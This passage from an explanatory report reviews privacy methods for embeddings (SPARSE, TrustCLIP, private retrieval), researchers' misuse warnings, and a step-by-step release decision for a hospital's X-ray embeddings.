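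SPARSE, the method of Tsai and colleagues, adds random noise to text embeddings, mostly to the numbers that encode what the data owner wants to hide. The owner lists sensitive words, such as names or diseases. SPARSE copies each training sentence without those words, then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the embedding. It chooses weights that let a classifier distinguish the two versions using as few numbers as possible. Numbers with larger weights receive more noise.

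The method offers a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. One embedding is at most e^(εd) times as likely as another to produce any given noisy vector, where d is the distance between the two embeddings measured relative to the noise. A smaller ε means more noise. The table shows how often, in per cent, an attack recovered sensitive words from embeddings of clinical notes with ε = 10.

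| Information | No noise | Equal noise on every number | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88 | 43 | 28 |
| Disease | 70 | 23 | 18 |
| Symptom | 83 | 38 | 29 |
| Age | 58 | 32 | 29 |

Noise also makes embeddings less useful. On STS12, a benchmark for judging how similar sentences are, SPARSE reduced leakage from 60% to 19% at this setting but lowered the score from 74 to 65. Equal noise left 22% leakage and a score of 61. With much less noise (ε = 40), the two methods were almost the same, at about 48% leakage.

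The main attack in these tests tries to reconstruct the text, but a simpler attack that directly predicts whether each word is present still recovered 30% of the sensitive words on STS12 at ε = 10, down from 53%. Numbers with a weight of zero get practically no noise, so the guarantee gives almost no protection to information stored only there. The custodian should release only one noisy version of each embedding, because averaging several would cancel much of the noise.

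*TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop an attacker from turning CLIP's image representations back into pictures. It adds a small neural network after CLIP, trained to keep a chosen task accurate while making an image generator reconstruct the original badly. On photographs of places, accuracy at recognising the scene fell only from 83.4% to 82.9%. The difference in appearance between originals and reconstructions, as measured by DreamSim, rose from 0.215 to 0.51. A stronger setting raised it to 0.80 and kept accuracy at 82.8%. Random noise that moved the representations equally far reduced accuracy to 12.5%.

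A determined attacker would retrain the generator on the protected representations, so the researchers tried this. The retrained generator's pixel accuracy was 11.04 decibels (higher means a more faithful copy), compared with 10.62 for the original generator and 13.58 on unprotected representations. The protection worked less well in a model that answers questions about images. DreamSim, which measures how different two images look, rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, while scores fell by 14.5% for counting objects and 12.2% for reading text.

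TrustCLIP blurs faces and textures but deliberately leaves the scene recognisable, so a searcher could probably still sort the photographs by place. The measures compare images, so they don't show whether a probe could predict a person's age or sex from the protected representations. A custodian who uses TrustCLIP or SPARSE therefore still has to run the attribute attacks.

### Hiding the query from the index owner

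Some safeguards protect the searcher instead. A patient who looks up a rare disease may not want the search company to know. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching a private collection of documents without showing the collection's owner the exact query.

1. The user's computer turns the query into a short binary code, with random changes, and sends it to the owner.
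2. The owner uses this code to draw up a shortlist of, say, 2,000 documents.
3. The user sends the precise query in encrypted form. The owner calculates its similarity to each document on the shortlist without decrypting anything, and returns the encrypted scores.
4. The user decrypts the scores and picks up to ten documents. A cryptographic exchange unlocks only those ten and doesn't tell the owner which ones they are.

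The owner sees the user's account, the altered code, the shortlist and the timing, but not the query, the scores or the chosen documents. In a test with 2.68 million passages, the method added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time a language model needed to find sources and write a short answer. Search quality stayed at about 99% of normal.

This privacy makes it much harder for the owner to police queries. At the setting that preserved search quality, a classifier could still infer a text's topic from the altered code almost as well as from an ordinary embedding. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.85 compared with 0.89. The owner could so notice an account that keeps asking about the wrong subject. But the system makes codes hard to tell apart when queries differ only in detail, as searches for collapsed lungs and for chest tubes might. It also doesn't check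 that the code matches the encrypted query, so a user could send a harmless code and then rank the shortlist by a forbidden attribute.

The owner can still limit how much each account extracts. Hua and colleagues use quotas, but their guarantees don't cover someone who opens many fake accounts. A cryptographic proof that every query comes from an approved list might restore some control, but their system doesn't include one. Private retrieval therefore suits collections in which any authorised user may read any document, such as medical literature. It is a poor fit for patients' records, because the same person may have a good reason to make one query but not another.

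### What researchers say about misuse

Shao and colleagues respond to the risk of profiling by presenting their work "strictly as tools for fairness evaluation and mitigation". That statement of intent doesn't stop anyone who downloads the code from using it for profiling. A platform that takes the risk seriously would keep the fitted directions private, because they are the part a profiler could use immediately.

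Tsai and colleagues warn that SPARSE may give less protection to groups or attributes missing from the owner's list because of how it distributes noise. In their tests, protecting one word also reduced leakage of similar words, by about 40% for words related to gender, but a custodian can't count on this for an unlisted illness. They also warn that the method could create a false sense of security and can't replace access controls, and that people could use it to hide harmful content from moderators.

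*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, from October 2026, gives the broadest warning, that people can apply such interventions to arbitrary concepts. In its method, the user sets a target for how strongly a representation should encode each concept, so the same tool can weaken or strengthen a concept. If a hospital used the tool to hide an illness, someone could set a higher target and make the illness easier to find. The paper also cautions that the intervention may not remove a concept completely and does not guarantee fairness, and it recommends careful validation before high-stakes use.

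The custodian still has to decide how to act on these warnings. A hospital could ask patients which attributes belong on the list and make one person responsible for approving every new target or query.

### A decision sequence for one release

Suppose a hospital has X-rays like those He and colleagues studied, and wants to publish edited embeddings with a label for collapsed lungs. Several research teams would use them to build detectors. The hospital can go through the following steps and stop at the first serious problem.

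1. **Need.** The hospital should stop if it could meet the same need by training one detector itself and sharing only that. Here the teams want to compare many designs, so it continues.
2. **Law.** It should stop if no exemption for health data covers the release. Suppose it has approval for a research project with named teams. This rules out publishing the embeddings to everyone, but the hospital can still consider sending them to those teams.
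3. **The permitted label.** The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. If the hospital finds this unacceptable, it should stop. It might accept the risk if the teams can't tell whose X-ray is whose.
4. **Linkage.** It should stop if a team can match the embeddings to other scans of the same patients. The brain scan results make this a real possibility, so the hospital has to run the test on its own X-rays, and exclude any team that holds such scans if matching works.
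5. **Attribute attacks.** It should stop if an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still detect the tube. After TC-LEACE the attack still succeeded, so the hospital should not send out these embeddings.
6. **Repair.** It can try a nonlinear eraser or add noise, then repeat the attacks. It should abandon the release if they still succeed, or if the edit makes detectors fail for some patients, as LEACE did for those with treated lungs.

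If no repair works, the hospital can let the approved teams train detectors on its own computers without giving them the vectors, the eraser or a search function that accepts arbitrary queries. TC-LEACE is still worth applying there because it makes it harder for linear detectors to use the tube as a shortcut. The hospital would also have to check each detector before a team takes it away. If a detector's scores distinguish treated from untreated patients with the same diagnosis, they reveal the treatment, and the detector should stay in the hospital.
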